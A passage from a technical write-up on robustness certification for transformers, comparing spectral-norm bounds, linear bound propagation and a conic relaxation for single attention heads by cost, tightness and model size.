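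The results cover only single heads. Certifying a prediction would also require bounding how far an input change can move the tokens that reach each head, then following the effect through all later blocks. Ataei applied the changes after layer normalization, so the certificate leaves out any amplification by that step. The table compares methods on heads that read only five tokens, where the relaxation took a median of 22 seconds per head with a varying query, and CROWN and α-CROWN took less than a second. With 13 tokens, the relaxation took 382 seconds. Its error is reliably small only for very small changes, and most heads leave that range once the radius exceeds about 0.4% of a token's length.

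### Comparison with the spectral-norm certificate

The spectral-norm column below describes networks built from Lipschitz parts, since the certificate has almost no value for an ordinary transformer.

| | Spectral-norm certificate | Linear propagation | Conic relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per input | one forward pass, once the norms are known | up to 21 seconds per radius tested, or 100 with tuned planes (three layers) | about 22 seconds per head for five tokens |
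| Region covered | one bound for all inputs and all tokens | a ball around one or two words of one input | a ball around each token that one head reads |
| Tightness | depends on the architecture, often very loose with attention | 7% to 29% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction (three layers, 2020) | error of about 10% of the output's movement at a radius of 1% |
| Largest model | 2 billion parameters without attention, 145 million with it | six layers of width 512 | single heads of GPT-2 small |

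For a two-layer transformer with standard normalization, a local bound can certify a much larger radius than the product bound. With ε = 0.00001 and a margin of 10, the model's four normalizations alone would limit the product bound's certified radius to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Shi and colleagues certified average radii of 0.002 to 0.003 for such models, which are millions of times larger but cover changes to only one word.
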